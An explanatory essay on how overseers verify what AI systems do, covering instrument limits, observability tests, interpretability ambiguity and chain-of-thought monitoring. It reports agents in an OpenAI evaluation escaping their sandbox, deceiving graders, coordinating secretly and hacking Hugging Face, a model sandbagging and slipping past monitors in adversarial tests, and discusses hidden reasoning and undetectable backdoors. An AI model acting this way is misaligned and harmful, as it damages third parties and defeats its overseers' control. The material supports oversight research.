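# When an AI system acts but the instruments show nothing: the limits of verifying its internal state

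## What it means for an AI system to act without being detected

Overseeing an AI system means finding out what it is doing and stepping in when it does something it should not. The overseer may be an engineer at the company that built the system, a firm that uses it, an outside auditor or a regulator. All of them work from readings, which are measured quantities such as the text the system wrote, the log of the commands it ran, or a score that another program computed from its internal numbers. An instrument is a procedure that turns raw data from a system into a reading. Examples include a monitor that scans a chatbot's messages for signs of fraud and a three-week audit.

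An AI system may have acted even though every instrument reading looks normal. For example, money has left an account, but the monitor raised no alarm. The overseer then has an empty result, which is an instrument's report that it found nothing. A system that did nothing wrong produces empty results, but so does one that misbehaved if the monitor was not running, was too weak, was developed in a different setting, or examined data in which the misconduct leaves no trace. To tell these cases apart, an overseer has to know roughly what happens between the words a system receives and the action it takes.

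### From text to action

Most current AI agents are built around a language model, a program that predicts the next piece of a text. It splits its input into tokens (words or fragments of words) and converts each token into a long list of numbers. A series of layers then transforms these lists, mixing in information from earlier tokens. Researchers call the intermediate numbers activations. The last layer produces a score, called a logit, for every token in the model's vocabulary. The program converts these scores into probabilities, picks one token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

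The weights are the fixed numbers that govern these transformations. Training sets them, and they then stay the same while the activations change with every input. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers design only the training process and in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) distinguishes standing dispositions, such as a sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France, from judgements active at this moment. In a network, standing dispositions would lie in the weights and active judgements in the activations. A copy of the weights therefore gives an overseer everything the model is disposed to do, but no record of what it has done.

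Ordinary software turns the model's text into action. When the model writes a command in an agreed format, the surrounding program carries it out, for example by sending an email, editing a file or ordering a payment, and then adds the result to the text that the model processes next. The command is therefore always text that someone could log, but it may contain little information about the computation that led to it, since different computations can produce the same payment order.

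Many models also write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer or act. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that this reasoning can reveal capabilities and risks that the final output alone does not show. The chain of thought consists of tokens like any other output, and the model's later computation draws on it, but nothing in the mechanism guarantees that it includes everything relevant.

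### What each level of access lets an overseer record

How much of this an overseer can capture depends on what the owner of the model allows.

| The overseer may use | What they can record | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Answers, their timing, visible actions | Everything between the prompt and the answer |
| Written reasoning | The chain of thought as well | Any computation the model does not write out |
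| Activations | Internal numbers at some or all layers | A ready-made meaning for those numbers |
| Weights | The whole model, which the overseer can run on any input | The original prompts, documents and tool results, unless someone kept them |
| The right to retrain | How behaviour changes after further training, which can bring out abilities the model had not shown | What the unaltered model computed during a past event |

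People in the field usually distinguish black-box, grey-box and white-box access, but they disagree about what "grey-box" means. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) counts a view of the raw chain of thought as black-box access. Its grey-box level adds a limited view of activations and permission to fine-tune the model on the evaluator's own data, and its white-box level adds full access to activations and the ability to change them. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) uses "grey-box" for an investigator who has logs, prompts and records of tool use, but no access to the model's internals. "A grey-box audit found nothing" could therefore mean that the auditors examined activations or that they had no access to them, so it is safer to ask for a list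 of the readings they took.

*Frontier AI Auditing* describes black-box access as typical of current third-party evaluations. Outside evaluators also have little time. Charnock and colleagues mention that two of them had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Companies limit access partly because seeing a model's internals makes it easier to reverse-engineer. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) observes that internal teams have the deepest technical access, but that outside researchers and users often come across behaviour that controlled tests never produce.

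Dehghantanha and Homayoun use an invented case to show how access affects what an investigator can conclude. A financial firm uses an AI assistant from an outside provider. Over several weeks, the assistant steers clients toward a fraudulent product, then triggers an unauthorised transaction. The provider, which holds the weights and training data, traces the behaviour to poisoned training examples with high confidence. The firm, which has its logs, can establish that its policy checks ran as configured and that a suspicious document in the assistant's database does not reproduce the behaviour by itself. This supports a medium-confidence finding. The regulator has transcripts and a version number for a model that the provider has since updated. It can show that harm occurred, but not whether the cause lay in the model or in what someone fed it. Because the case is invented, it supports an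 argument about what each party could conclude but doesn't show how often investigations go this way.

More access to a model helps auditors with some questions more than others. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) simulated auditors by training small neural networks to do an audit task, and varied each network's size, data and access to the audited model. One task was to estimate the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. Access to the internals reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.03, while using a larger auditing network reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10. This makes sense because the difference can be calculated from the model's outputs alone. The results were different for questions about deception.

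### Recordable, and mostly unrecorded

Every activation is a number held in a chip's memory at some moment, and whoever runs the model can copy it. Sharkey and colleagues stress that this gives researchers a degree of access and control that no biological system permits. In principle, instruments can read any part of a digital model's internal state. If such a model acts and its overseers detect nothing, they had no instrument running, the instrument was not strong enough, or they could not interpret the numbers.

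The first lack is common. Hardly anyone keeps a model's activations by default, in good part because they take up so much storage. A model with 80 layers and 8,000 numbers per token at each layer produces 640,000 activations for one token and 6.4 billion for a session of 10,000 tokens. At two bytes per number, that is about 13 gigabytes, while the text of the same session would fit into some 50 kilobytes.

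Dehghantanha and Homayoun rank nine kinds of evidence by how fast they decay. Activations come first, because the hardware may overwrite them within a single request. The researchers call recovering them after the event "largely aspirational" and say that it usually requires instrumentation set up before the incident. The full text in the model's context when it acted comes next, and is usually lost with the request unless the operator logs it. Weights and training data last longest but tend to stay with the provider, so an affected outsider may be unable to examine them even after the other evidence is gone.

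Replay partly solves this problem. Anyone who has the weights and the exact text can run the text through the model again and recompute the activations. Goyal and colleagues obtained the internal readings for their lie-detection experiments this way, from stored transcripts. Replay works only if the model is the same one. Providers sometimes update or withdraw a version without notice, so Dehghantanha and Homayoun want "model version attestation", a verifiable and timestamped link between an observed behaviour and the version, settings and retrieved documents behind it. No such mechanism is standard yet.

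Storing a system's activations does not reveal what they mean, and someone who has only stored them has not yet looked for anything. In *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that activations are hard to decode and that even the tools built to interpret them give complex outputs. Chalmers explains why a partial decoding can mislead. If an instrument shows that the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model could be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction never to do so. Even if the instrument recovers the complete proposition, it still matters whether the system holds it as a goal, a belief about the world or a supposition for the sake of argument. The ideal would be what Chalmers calls "thought logging", a running record of all the relevant attitudes of this kind in a system. He treats it as a long-term project on which partial progress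 should be possible.

The effect itself is another source of evidence, as a well-known case in physics shows. In radioactive beta decay, a nucleus emits an electron, and physicists in the 1920s found that these electrons had a continuous range of energies instead of the single value they expected. *Pauli's letter of the 4th of December 1930* proposed that an unseen neutral particle carried off the missing energy. Pauli (1930) called this a desperate remedy to save the conservation of energy, and admitted that physicists should have seen such particles much earlier if they existed. The case for the particle, later named the neutrino, rested on its effects for more than 25 years, until Frederick Reines and Clyde Cowan detected it. They informed Pauli by telegram on 14 June 1956, as CERN's *Neutrinos detected at last!* recounts.

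The parallel is useful up to a point. An unauthorised payment with clean monitor logs is like the missing energy: the overseer can infer that some process took place which the readings do not cover, and can't assume from clean readings that nothing happened. The overseer can infer much less about what the process was. Pauli could put an upper bound on the mass of his particle because physicists had an exact conservation law to reason from. Nobody has such a law for AI systems, and a single payment is compatible with a poisoned model, a forged instruction or an honest mistake. A process may also have no visible effect, in which case detecting it depends entirely on how good the instruments are.

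### Four reasons for an empty reading

Two numbers describe how good an instrument is. Sensitivity is the share of real cases it catches, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases it flags. Lowering the threshold for an alarm raises both. An instrument with a sensitivity of 30 per cent returns an empty result in seven out of ten real cases, and those results look the same as results from cases where there was nothing to find. Explaining an empty result therefore requires knowledge about the instrument beyond the result itself.

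The simplest reason an instrument shows nothing is that nobody was running it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes evaluations in July 2026 during which the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had chain-of-thought monitors, but they were not running on those evaluations. Missing data of this kind should not change anyone's estimate of what the system did. The right response is to run the instrument afterward on whatever transcripts survive, and to have it in place before the next event. Regulation may help a little with having instruments in place. Dehghantanha and Homayoun note that the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to support automatic recording of events, though a log of events contains no activations.

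An instrument can also be running and miss a signal below its detection limit, the smallest signal it catches reliably at a stated false alarm rate. Goyal and colleagues, for example, tested lie detectors on four openly available language models whose system prompts sometimes told them to deceive. They counted a reply as a lie if a model told to deceive gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answers correctly. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a detector scores a random lie above a random honest reply; 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. For detectors without access to the hidden layers (the layers between input and output), going from 100 training transcripts to 3,000 raised the score by about 0.17, to 0.90. The clues were already in the text and the word probabilities, but the detector trained on 100 transcripts missed many of them. The remedy is to strengthen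 the instrument and state its limit next to the result. More training data can strengthen it, and so can access to a hidden layer. With one hidden layer added, the score was 0.92 with 100 transcripts and 0.98 with 3,000.

The risk is greater when a strong instrument is invalid in the setting where someone uses it. With full access and all the data, the detectors of Goyal and colleagues averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they had trained on and 0.67 on new kinds. In one new kind, a model under pressure from a harmful request picks a different answer from the one it gives in neutral conditions. There the detectors for two of the models fell to 0.49 and 0.47, no better than chance. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the detectors had partly learned to recognise traces of an instruction to lie, which nobody had given these models. This explanation is plausible but not established. More training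 data of the old kind made results slightly worse on average. Before trusting an instrument that detects nothing, an overseer should test it on known lies and known honest replies from the same setting, because an excellent score in another setting is weak evidence that it works in this one.

Finally, the readings may be unable to distinguish the two states at all. In a third task, Goyal and colleagues imagined a developer who answers an auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. Auditors who received only the yes-or-no prediction scored about 0.50, which is chance, however much data or computing power they had. The audited models were small classifiers with five input features, so the exact figures will not carry over to language models. A chance score can also mean that the researchers did not find the best method, but in this task a cleverer auditor with the same readings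 would also fail, because both answers are ordinary and neither shows which input it came from.

When an overseer's readings cannot separate two states, more of the same data does not help, and the overseer needs a different kind of reading. Adding the classifier's logit raised the average score by 0.08, the last hidden layer by a further 0.06, and the first hidden layer, which is nearest the input, by another 0.05. An auditor with a private copy of the classifier could do even better by running the query on the copy and comparing the answers. An overseer can often use a formal test of observability to work out beforehand whether a given set of readings can separate two states. If they cannot and no further access is available, the auditor should report that the audit cannot settle the question.

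## Checking whether the readings could tell two internal states apart

Before switching a machine on, engineers can test whether its sensor readings will be enough to determine its internal state. The test is based on observability, a concept the engineer Rudolf Kalman introduced in 1960. An internal state is observable if no other state would give the same readings for as long as anyone watches.

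### A machine with two internal numbers

A simple example is a machine whose internal state consists of two numbers, x₁ and x₂. At each step, x₁ halves and x₂ grows by 10 per cent. A sensor reads only x₁. In matrix form, the update rule is A = [[0.5, 0], [0, 1.1]], where each inner bracket is a row, and the sensor is C = [1 0].

The first reading equals C times the starting state, the second CA times it, the third CA² times it, and so on, so each reading gives one equation about the starting state. For a machine with n internal numbers, an engineer stacks the rows C, CA and so on up to CAⁿ⁻¹ into the observability matrix and finds its rank, which is the number of independent rows. The state is observable exactly when the rank is n. Later rows can't raise the rank because they are combinations of the first n.

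Here the rows are [1 0] and [0.5 0]. The second is half the first, so the rank is 1, one short of the 2 needed. The sensor shows 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on, whatever the value of x₂. If x₂ starts at 1, it passes 100 at step 49 without affecting the readings.

Suppose one entry changes, so that A = [[0.5, 0.1], [0, 1.1]] and a tenth of x₂ is added to x₁ at each step. The rows of the observability matrix become [1 0] and [0.5 0.1], and its rank is 2. Two readings from the same sensor are now enough to calculate the hidden number. The starting value of x₂ is ten times the difference between the second reading and half the first.

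| Step | Reading if x₂ starts at 0 | Reading if x₂ starts at 1, no leak | Reading if x₂ starts at 1, leak of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.326 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.433 |

The rank gives a yes-or-no answer and ignores noise. With a leak of 0.001 instead of 0.1, the rank is still 2, but a sensor that cannot detect differences below 0.05 would show nothing unusual until step 36, when x₂ has grown from 1 to about 31. A process that has effects can go undetected only if those effects fall outside what the overseer measures or stay below the noise. If they stay below the noise, a longer record may reveal the process, but perhaps too late.

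An overseer rarely needs to know the whole internal state, and control theory has a version of the test for a single question. The engineer adds a row representing the question to the test's matrix, and if the rank goes up, the readings do not contain the answer. In the machine without a leak, the row for "how large is x₂?" is [0 1]. Adding it raises the rank from 1 to 2, so the sensor's readings cannot determine x₂.

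### Language models with hidden text

For neural networks too, we can ask whether two internal states that differ in the respect that matters could produce the same readings. Neural networks are not linear, so a simple count of rows can't answer this question.

*Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models* (Liu, Soatto and colleagues, 2024) examines whether someone who sees only a model's text can determine its internal state. A standard language model carries only the text from one step to the next, up to the maximum length it can process. Someone who sees the whole prompt and every token after it therefore sees everything the model is working from, which makes replay possible. Someone who missed the prompt can also see everything once the model has written enough to push the prompt out of its context window. In this restricted sense, the model is observable from its text alone.

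When the provider hides the system prompt from the user, different internal states can produce the same visible text. Liu and colleagues gave two older models, GPT-2 and LLaMA-2-7B, many single-token hidden prompts, kept the visible prompt the same, and compared up to 100 tokens of output. The largest group of hidden prompts that led to identical text made up 35 per cent of those tried with GPT-2 and 20 per cent with LLaMA-2-7B. When the hidden prompts were blends of ten tokens, the figures were 70 and 15 per cent.

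The choice of question made a large difference. When the visible prompt was optimised to draw out differences, the largest group in GPT-2 shrank to about 1 per cent of the hidden prompts. An auditor who picks questions well can therefore separate far more internal states than one who only watches ordinary traffic, though never all of them in this experiment. These percentages should not be applied to current products, because a one-token hidden prompt is a mild case and the program always chose the most probable next token. An auditor who has the complete text, including system prompts, retrieved documents and tool results, is still in a much better position than one who has only the visible conversation.

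### The same behaviour from different mechanisms

Even a complete list of a system's inputs and outputs may be useless for answering questions about how it reaches those outputs. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a counterpart to Kalman's test that accounts for noise. They start from a claim about a network's mechanism and look for the most similar mechanism that would make the claim false. Their "information distance" is the average evidence per trial that distinguishes the two mechanisms under the best available choice of experiments.

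If the distance is zero, as with the machine without a leak, no number of trials can establish the claim. If the distance is D, establishing the claim with an error probability of at most α takes at least log(1/α)/D trials on average. At an error probability of 5 per cent, the logarithm is about 3, so a distance of 0.01 requires an average of at least about 300 trials. When D is very small, as with the tiny leak, the readings can establish the claim, but only after many trials.

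Their clearest example is a pair of tiny networks. In one, signals loop back among four noisy units; in the other, signals run forward along a chain. At a fixed delay, both produce the same outputs for the same inputs, but they differ in integrated information, a measure of how far a system's parts work as a whole. The first has 0.28 bits and the second has zero. A contested theory identifies this quantity with consciousness, but they use it only as a property that behaviour does not determine. An experimenter who sets inputs and records outputs at that delay gains no evidence about which network it is, however long the experiment runs. Recording a single interior unit gives odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the correct network after about 17 trials, and recording all four units gives the same odds after about four.

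Even almost complete access can fail to distinguish internal states. When the researchers left one of four units unrecorded, networks gave identical data even though their integrated information differed by up to 1.13 bits, close to the 1.21-bit maximum for any four-unit system. With two units unrecorded, passive recordings of any length showed only the product of the two units' reliabilities, but setting one of those units by hand once was enough to separate cases that had looked the same. The researchers chose integrated information because it makes a hard test, so missing recordings may matter less for other properties. Still, an auditor who has nearly all of the activations should ask whether the missing ones could change the conclusion.

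The theory also gives grounds for optimism about narrow questions. In seven language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, He and colleagues established 220 of 223 claims about circuits, which are subsets of a network's components that carry out a task. Many such claims are positive, meaning that some small set of components can do the task, and researchers can prove them by finding one set that works. An empty result is a negative claim, like the claim that no set works, and proving it requires ruling out every candidate. GPT-2 small, for example, has 144 attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. The finding that no single head or pair of heads was sufficient for one grammatical task covers 10,440 sets, and including triples would add nearly half a million.

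### Complete recordings and competing explanations

Even a complete recording of a network's activations does not settle what the network is doing with them. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data and the assumptions allow only one value for it. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) examines whether explanations of networks are identifiable in a similar sense, meaning that the standards interpretability researchers use allow only one account of how a network works.

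They chose a network small enough to search exhaustively, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, and trained it to compute XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Their first method started from the network. They deleted neurons and connections in every possible way and kept the 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. For each circuit, they then listed the ways to assign a logic gate, such as AND or OR, to every neuron so that each gate fitted its neuron's activity. The circuits had an average of 535.8 such interpretations each, or 45,543 in all.

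The second method started from an algorithm. Méloux and colleagues took two logical formulas for XOR and searched for neurons that could correspond to each intermediate step. To test a match, they copied a neuron's activity from a run on one input into a run on another and checked whether the output changed as the formula predicted. Both formulas passed without error, in 159 different ways of matching steps to neurons.

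As the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first method and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates, perhaps because less of the network was unused. Preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one.

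These totals overstate how many different explanations there are. In one network that the paper lists in full, the formulas "A or B, but not both" and "not (both or neither)" fit the same neurons, with "on" and "off" swapped. Other explanations differ in substance because they place a step in a different neuron. XOR has only four possible inputs, and all the explanations predict the same output for each. An overseer of a large model faces a further problem, because two explanations could fit every input tested so far but predict different outputs for an untested one.

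Méloux and colleagues concede that toy networks differ drastically from language models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models has to show that it does. Two newer experiments suggest that it persists in a milder form. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, gave three models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters questions that need two facts in a row, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to Simba and then to Scar. Copying the activity of 12 chosen neurons from a simpler question made the models stop halfway and prefer "Simba". He then tried all 4,096 subsets of the 12. In 17 of the 28 questions where the full group changed the preferred answer, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it alone. An auditor who finds one group of neurons that controls a behaviour therefore cannot assume that it is the only one.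 Such pairs were more common when the model was unsure of its answer, though Yavuz treats that pattern as exploratory.

Circuits with different components can still perform the same computation. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, ran an automated search for circuits on five models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was to copy a token from earlier in a sequence, and they varied only how common the tokens were. The 75 resulting circuits looked specialised for rare or common tokens, but those found with rare tokens also worked on common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a shared core recovered at least 99 per cent of the performance.

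To make sure that their tests could detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues also trained small models to follow two separate rules and confirmed that the tests distinguished them. They interpret the main result to mean that the search picks one of many interchangeable circuits each time. Two easy safeguards are repeating the search to keep only the connections that recur, and using a strict score. A common, looser way of testing a circuit also lets through connections that the search had not selected, which inflated accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

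Another proposal, *Intrinsic Structure* (2026), would remove the ambiguity mathematically. It treats a model's layers as successive moments of a dynamical system, much like the steps of the two-number machine, and breaks the computation into modes, which are patterns that the system carries forward in a regular way. The aim is a decomposition that provably belongs to the trained model and does not depend on the procedure used to find it. If this works, researchers would agree on the parts but would still have to find out what each one means.

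### Whether there is an explanation to find

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue that despite the many rival accounts, networks contain true explanations and not only descriptions that people find convenient. They reason that a network that performs well on new data must have picked up regularities in its training data. Those regularities allow a shorter description of the data, and the network's own intermediate steps embody one. Researchers can therefore try to extract an explanation that is already there.

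An explanation is "behaviourally faithful" if it gives the same outputs as the network. It meets a stricter standard, "explanatorily faithful", if its intermediate steps also match the network's activations layer by layer. The two networks of He and colleagues with identical outputs show why the first standard is too weak. Méloux and colleagues similarly suggest that an explanation should account for all of a network's internal states and justify whatever it leaves out. Taken to its limit, however, the stricter standard favours a complete copy of the network, which matches every step but explains nothing, so someone has to decide how much detail to give up.

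Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that how precise an explanation must be depends on its purpose. A guarantee about a safety-critical system needs a more precise explanation than a rough attempt to steer one. They also accept that every method relies on some theory. A sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites activations as a sum of a few components, is built on the assumption that a model's concepts combine in this way. If that assumption is wrong for some concept, the tool may miss it, and the empty result will reflect the assumption as much as the model.

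Ayonrinde and Jaburi also concede that the explanations they have in mind cover only the model, while the system that acts also includes tools, memory and sometimes other models. An accurate account of one model may therefore not explain the behaviour of the whole system. They concede too that a network may rely on "alien concepts", which matter to its computation but which humans cannot grasp even with help. Interpretability can succeed only if such concepts are few or unimportant. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this hope the Principle of Explanatory Optimism and offer it as a conjecture, without arguing that it is true. For now, an overseer who is told that no harmful concept was found should not assume the search covered every concept the model uses.

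### Why nobody can check every input

Even a perfect explanation of one run does not show what the model would do on inputs nobody has tried. Rice's theorem seems to rule out any general answer. Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

The proof uses Alan Turing's earlier discovery that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will ever finish. Suppose someone had a perfect checker for the property "never sends a payment". They could take any program, block its own payments, and add an instruction to send one payment after it finishes. The checker's result for the combined program would show whether the original ever finishes. Since no procedure can do this for every program, the perfect checker can't exist.

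Rice's theorem concerns procedures that must work for all programs, including those that run forever with unlimited memory, so it does not strictly apply to a finite network with bounded input. A language model has a fixed list of tokens and a maximum input length, so the number of possible inputs is finite, and each pass through the layers ends after a fixed number of operations. In principle, someone could run every input and look at the results. An agent with tools and outside storage is closer to a general program, but capping its steps, its storage and the data it can receive makes the number of cases finite again. The theorem also covers only what a program computes, not which of two mechanisms produced the same output.

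In any case, there are too many possible inputs to test them all. With 100,000 possible tokens in each of 10 positions, there are 100,000¹⁰, or 10⁵⁰, different inputs. A computer that tested a billion billion of them every second would need about 3 × 10²⁴ years, more than a hundred trillion times the age of the universe. Ten tokens make only a short sentence, and current models accept many thousands. If one particular ten-token phrase triggered a harmful action, a million random phrases of that length would have about a 1 in 10⁴⁴ chance of including it. Auditors therefore need to narrow the search, either by guessing what a trigger would look like or by examining the model's internals for signs of one.

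Narrowing the search cannot always work, because cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions about which problems are hard to compute, that some planted behaviours cannot feasibly be detected. This is a worst-case result about what a skilled adversary could build on purpose. It has little bearing on models that come out of ordinary training, where nobody has arranged the weights to defeat inspection, though that does not mean the behaviours of ordinary models are easy to find. An overseer should worry most about the result when the model comes from a supplier who had both the skill and a motive to hide something in it.

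## Reading what the system writes and what was logged

Nobody can test every input in advance, so overseers also have to watch a system while it works. The easiest evidence to collect is the reasoning a model writes before it acts and the log of its commands and their results.

### How a chain-of-thought monitor works

A chain-of-thought monitor is usually a second language model. The operator gives it the first model's written reasoning and actions, with a description of what to look for, and it returns a score. If the score passes a threshold, software alerts a staff member or holds the action until someone has reviewed it.

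The agent's written reasoning helps the monitor because many actions are ambiguous. An agent that lists the files on a server may be looking for its own data or for somebody's password, and the command is the same in both cases. If the agent wrote down why it wants the list, the monitor can tell the two cases apart, possibly before any harm is done.

OpenAI's August 2026 technical report on the Hugging Face break-in describes the company's current monitoring setup. Its monitors check reasoning, tool use and sequences of actions for signs of deception, cheating, data theft and attempts to get around security. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces, and it pages people at any hour for the most severe alerts. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

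### When a model has to write its reasoning down

How much a monitor can learn from the chain of thought depends on how much the model needs it. A standard model passes information through its layers in a fixed order, once per token. A layer can use the activations of earlier tokens, but only those from the layers below it, so earlier tokens don't lengthen the chain of steps. Counting one step per layer, a model with 80 layers can carry out at most 80 steps that each depend on the last before it has to write a token. That token then goes back in at the first layer, where the model can build on it.

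A calculation of 500 such steps with no shortcut therefore has to pass through the text at least six times. Similarly, an agent making a long plan has to compare options, track which ones failed and choose the next, and it will probably write much of this down where a monitor can find it.

A model can do short computations without writing anything down. Deciding to give a wrong answer takes very few steps, so a model could sandbag, meaning deliberately perform below its true ability in a test, without mentioning it in its written reasoning. A model that sabotages a program might write pages of reasoning about the programming and nothing about the flaw it leaves in. Even when reasoning has to pass through text, it could be in shorthand or hidden in innocent-looking sentences using a code, a technique called steganography.

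The number of silent steps also depends on the model's design. A looped transformer sends information through some of its layers several times before it produces a token. Looping all 80 layers four times would allow 320 steps instead of 80. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), OpenAI used looping in GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it released in September 2026. Several safety experts were alarmed, mostly because they feared that other companies would copy the technique and extend it until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitoring. The trade news site Forkast blames the design for making Astra's reasoning harder to read, though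 changes in training could have had the same effect.

### How much current models reveal

*Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, quotes OpenAI's definition of monitorability as the extent to which a model's chain of thought contains incriminating information about its misbehaviour. In non-adversarial tests of monitorability, OpenAI does nothing to change the signals the model gives the monitor. In adversarial tests, it gives the model an incentive to evade monitoring.

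OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September, reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could sandbag undetected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. Astra is also better at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought. Forkast puts this "controllability" at 60.9 per cent, up from 16.1 per cent for Sol, and calls the rise an improvement. The rise is bad for oversight, because a model that can shape its reasoning on request can also leave things out.

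OpenAI points out that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It also saw no evidence of steganography, and infers that the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. The inference makes sense, since a model that doesn't encode hidden reasoning in its text can hide only what it can compute without writing it down. But finding no evidence of steganography is informative only to the extent that the search was likely to detect a hidden code if there had been one. The drop in monitorability is also not confined to short answers. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's finding that Astra was significantly less monitorable than Sol at most output lengths. A model may leave incriminating information out of a long chain of thought even though there is room for it.

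Lower monitorability makes a drop in flagged misbehaviour harder to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. Suppose Sol misbehaved 100 times and a monitor caught 80 per cent of cases, giving 80 flags. Forty flags for Astra could mean that it misbehaved 50 times and the monitor worked as well as before, or that it misbehaved 100 times and the monitor caught only 40 per cent. If the flags depended even partly on the chain of thought, we can't tell from the count alone which explanation is right. OpenAI has other evidence that Astra behaves better, including tests of whether it stays within its authorised scope.

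OpenAI has since added a warning of this kind to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). A revision of 9 September says that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. It also says that OpenAI's measure of "metagaming", reasoning about how graders or monitors will judge the model, covers only what the model writes in its chain of thought. The measure would not detect unspoken awareness of being tested.

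There was some warning before the decline. In mid-2025, Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers co-wrote a paper that called chain-of-thought monitoring valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

A readable chain of thought helps only if someone reads it in time. In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a software vulnerability into a working attack, and meant to keep the agents isolated from the internet. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and OpenAI found that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. The agents looked for ways to cheat, escaped their test environment, and broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July.

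OpenAI's staff had several chances to notice.

| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent use a message board and saw cases of forbidden internet access | OpenAI's report mentions no response |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged unusual network activity, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using an internal server as a message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
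| 5 July | After the server failed, responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control of it | They took it offline and replaced it; cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered a security incident | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual account activity, and responders traced it to ExploitGym | They began stopping the runs |
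| 20 July | Responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored | They contacted Hugging Face |

Hugging Face had seen the effects but did not know what caused them, and OpenAI knew that its agents had misbehaved but not that they had attacked another company. The companies made the connection on 20 July, a week after the last intrusion, when Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials OpenAI had found and that the name of OpenAI's server had turned up in its own investigation.

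The June and July alerts came from tools that monitor networks, servers and accounts. OpenAI had concentrated its chain-of-thought monitors on its internal coding agents, not on research runs like this one. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered a faster response.

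OpenAI claims that its current monitoring system would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. There was enough time for this, since OpenAI's timeline shows about 60 hours between the first message on the agents' new board and the first confirmed leak of Hugging Face data. There was also plenty of evidence, since the models wrote very explicitly in their reasoning about trying to deceive the graders.

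However, OpenAI expanded the system after the incident, when it knew what to look for, so success on this case is weak evidence that the system will catch the next one. OpenAI gives no false alarm rate, and staff soon stop taking alerts seriously if most of them are false. The claim also covers only the alert, not how staff respond to it. On 27 June, people investigated a real alert, found the message board and let the run continue. The new rule that staff should pause a run unless they can show that the alert is false may matter as much as the monitor.

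Reading the stored reasoning was useful even after the incident. OpenAI searched the reasoning from millions of past training and test runs. It found that cheating had become more common over the training runs that contributed to the incident, and that training had rewarded some of it. The agents' habit of leaving notes for one another also dated from training. The records already contained all of this, but nobody had searched them for it.

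Anthropic had a similar gap. In July, the company disclosed that Claude models had hacked three companies during testing, according to *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026). Those models were also running without the safety monitoring that Anthropic uses on its public versions.

### What the outside investigators had to work with

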